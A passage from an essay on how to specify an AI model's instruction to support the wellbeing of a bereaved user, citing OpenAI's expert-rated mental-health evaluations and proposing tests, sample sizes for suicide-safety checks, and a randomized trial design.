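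OpenAI relied on clinicians to define a good reply. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and that an update produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour than the earlier model did, as judged by an expert rubric. If 100 in every 1,000 sensitive replies had been inadequate before, 20 to 35 would be inadequate afterwards. This is good evidence that the replies changed in the direction the experts wanted, but it doesn't measure what happened to the people who read them. When clinicians rated the same replies, they agreed in only 71% to 77% of cases, so even a perfect model would displease some of them fairly often.

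OpenAI also appointed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in the same month, whose eight members study subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and how people use technology. The council advises OpenAI, which remains responsible for its own decisions. That division of labour is reasonable, but the council's advice isn't a substitute for asking bereaved people what they want to hear.

### Rewriting the instruction for the bereaved user

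None of these documents or measurements would tell an assistant what to do about the widow's 4.8 hours of sleep. Here is one way to rewrite "support the user's wellbeing" so that it answers all five choices:

1. The good. Write the letter accurately. Beyond that, what matters is whether the user can do the things she has said she wants to do. Do not try to improve her mood or her hours of sleep for their own sake.
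2. The comparison group. To judge whether she is safe to do something, such as drive, compare her with what the task requires. Otherwise compare her only with her own account of how she usually is. Do not tell her that her grief or sleep is normal or abnormal unless she asks, and then say which group you are comparing her with.
3. The cut-off. Raise sleep or mood if she says that it is stopping her from doing something she wants to do, or if there is a sign of danger to her or anyone else. A passing mention is not enough. Make one remark, and drop the subject if she does not take it up.
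4. Whose values count. Her view of how to mourn decides, even if her family, her doctor or the developer would prefer something else. Danger to life is the exception.
5. The effect. Judge a reply against one that offered brief condolences and wrote the letter. If her life may be in danger, judge it against what a trained crisis counsellor would have done.

Under this instruction, the assistant gives the woman a sentence of condolence and her letter. If she adds that she is driving a coach to Leeds in the morning, the assistant should say something about driving on so little sleep.

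A developer could test for some failures before release. To test the second clause, they could run the same conversation twice, noting in one version that women of her age average 7.0 hours of sleep and in the other that bereaved women average 5.8. If the assistant volunteers a warning in only one version, it is still using a population norm. To test the fourth clause, they could vary whether she is awake because of prayer, a night shift or old films. The instruction fails if the assistant accepts her staying up to pray but tries to change her staying up to watch films.

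Testing how an assistant responds to danger takes many more conversations. If an assistant responds properly in all of 300 test conversations about suicide, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1.2 million users a week having such conversations, it would then fail 12,000 people a week. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 test conversations without a failure, and the limit holds for real use only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

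Only a trial could show whether the instruction helps anyone. The developer would recruit users who had recently lost someone and randomly assign half to an assistant with the full instruction and half to one that offers condolences and does the task. Both versions would keep the response to danger. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 1,570 people in each group. After four weeks, someone other than the assistant would ask participants how much of what they had wanted to do they had managed, how often they had seen friends and family, and whether any of the assistant's remarks had been unwelcome.

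The developer should write down in advance what would count as failure. The instruction fails if people who got the full version managed to do less of what they wanted than the others, even if they were in a better mood. It also fails if fewer than about one remark in six helped, assuming, as before, that a helpful remark does five times as much good as an unhelpful one does harm. The developer should check these results separately for groups such as people who live alone or keep religious vigils.

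The third clause is the most likely to be wrong, because some people are too depressed to say that anything is stopping them. The assistant would write their letters without commenting on their mood. To check for this, clinicians could interview a random sample of participants from both halves, without knowing which version each had used, and identify those with severe depression. If many of those people had told the assistant they felt low and it had not remarked on it, a passing mention should be enough to prompt a remark. The developer would then have to accept that the assistant will bother more people who are only grieving.
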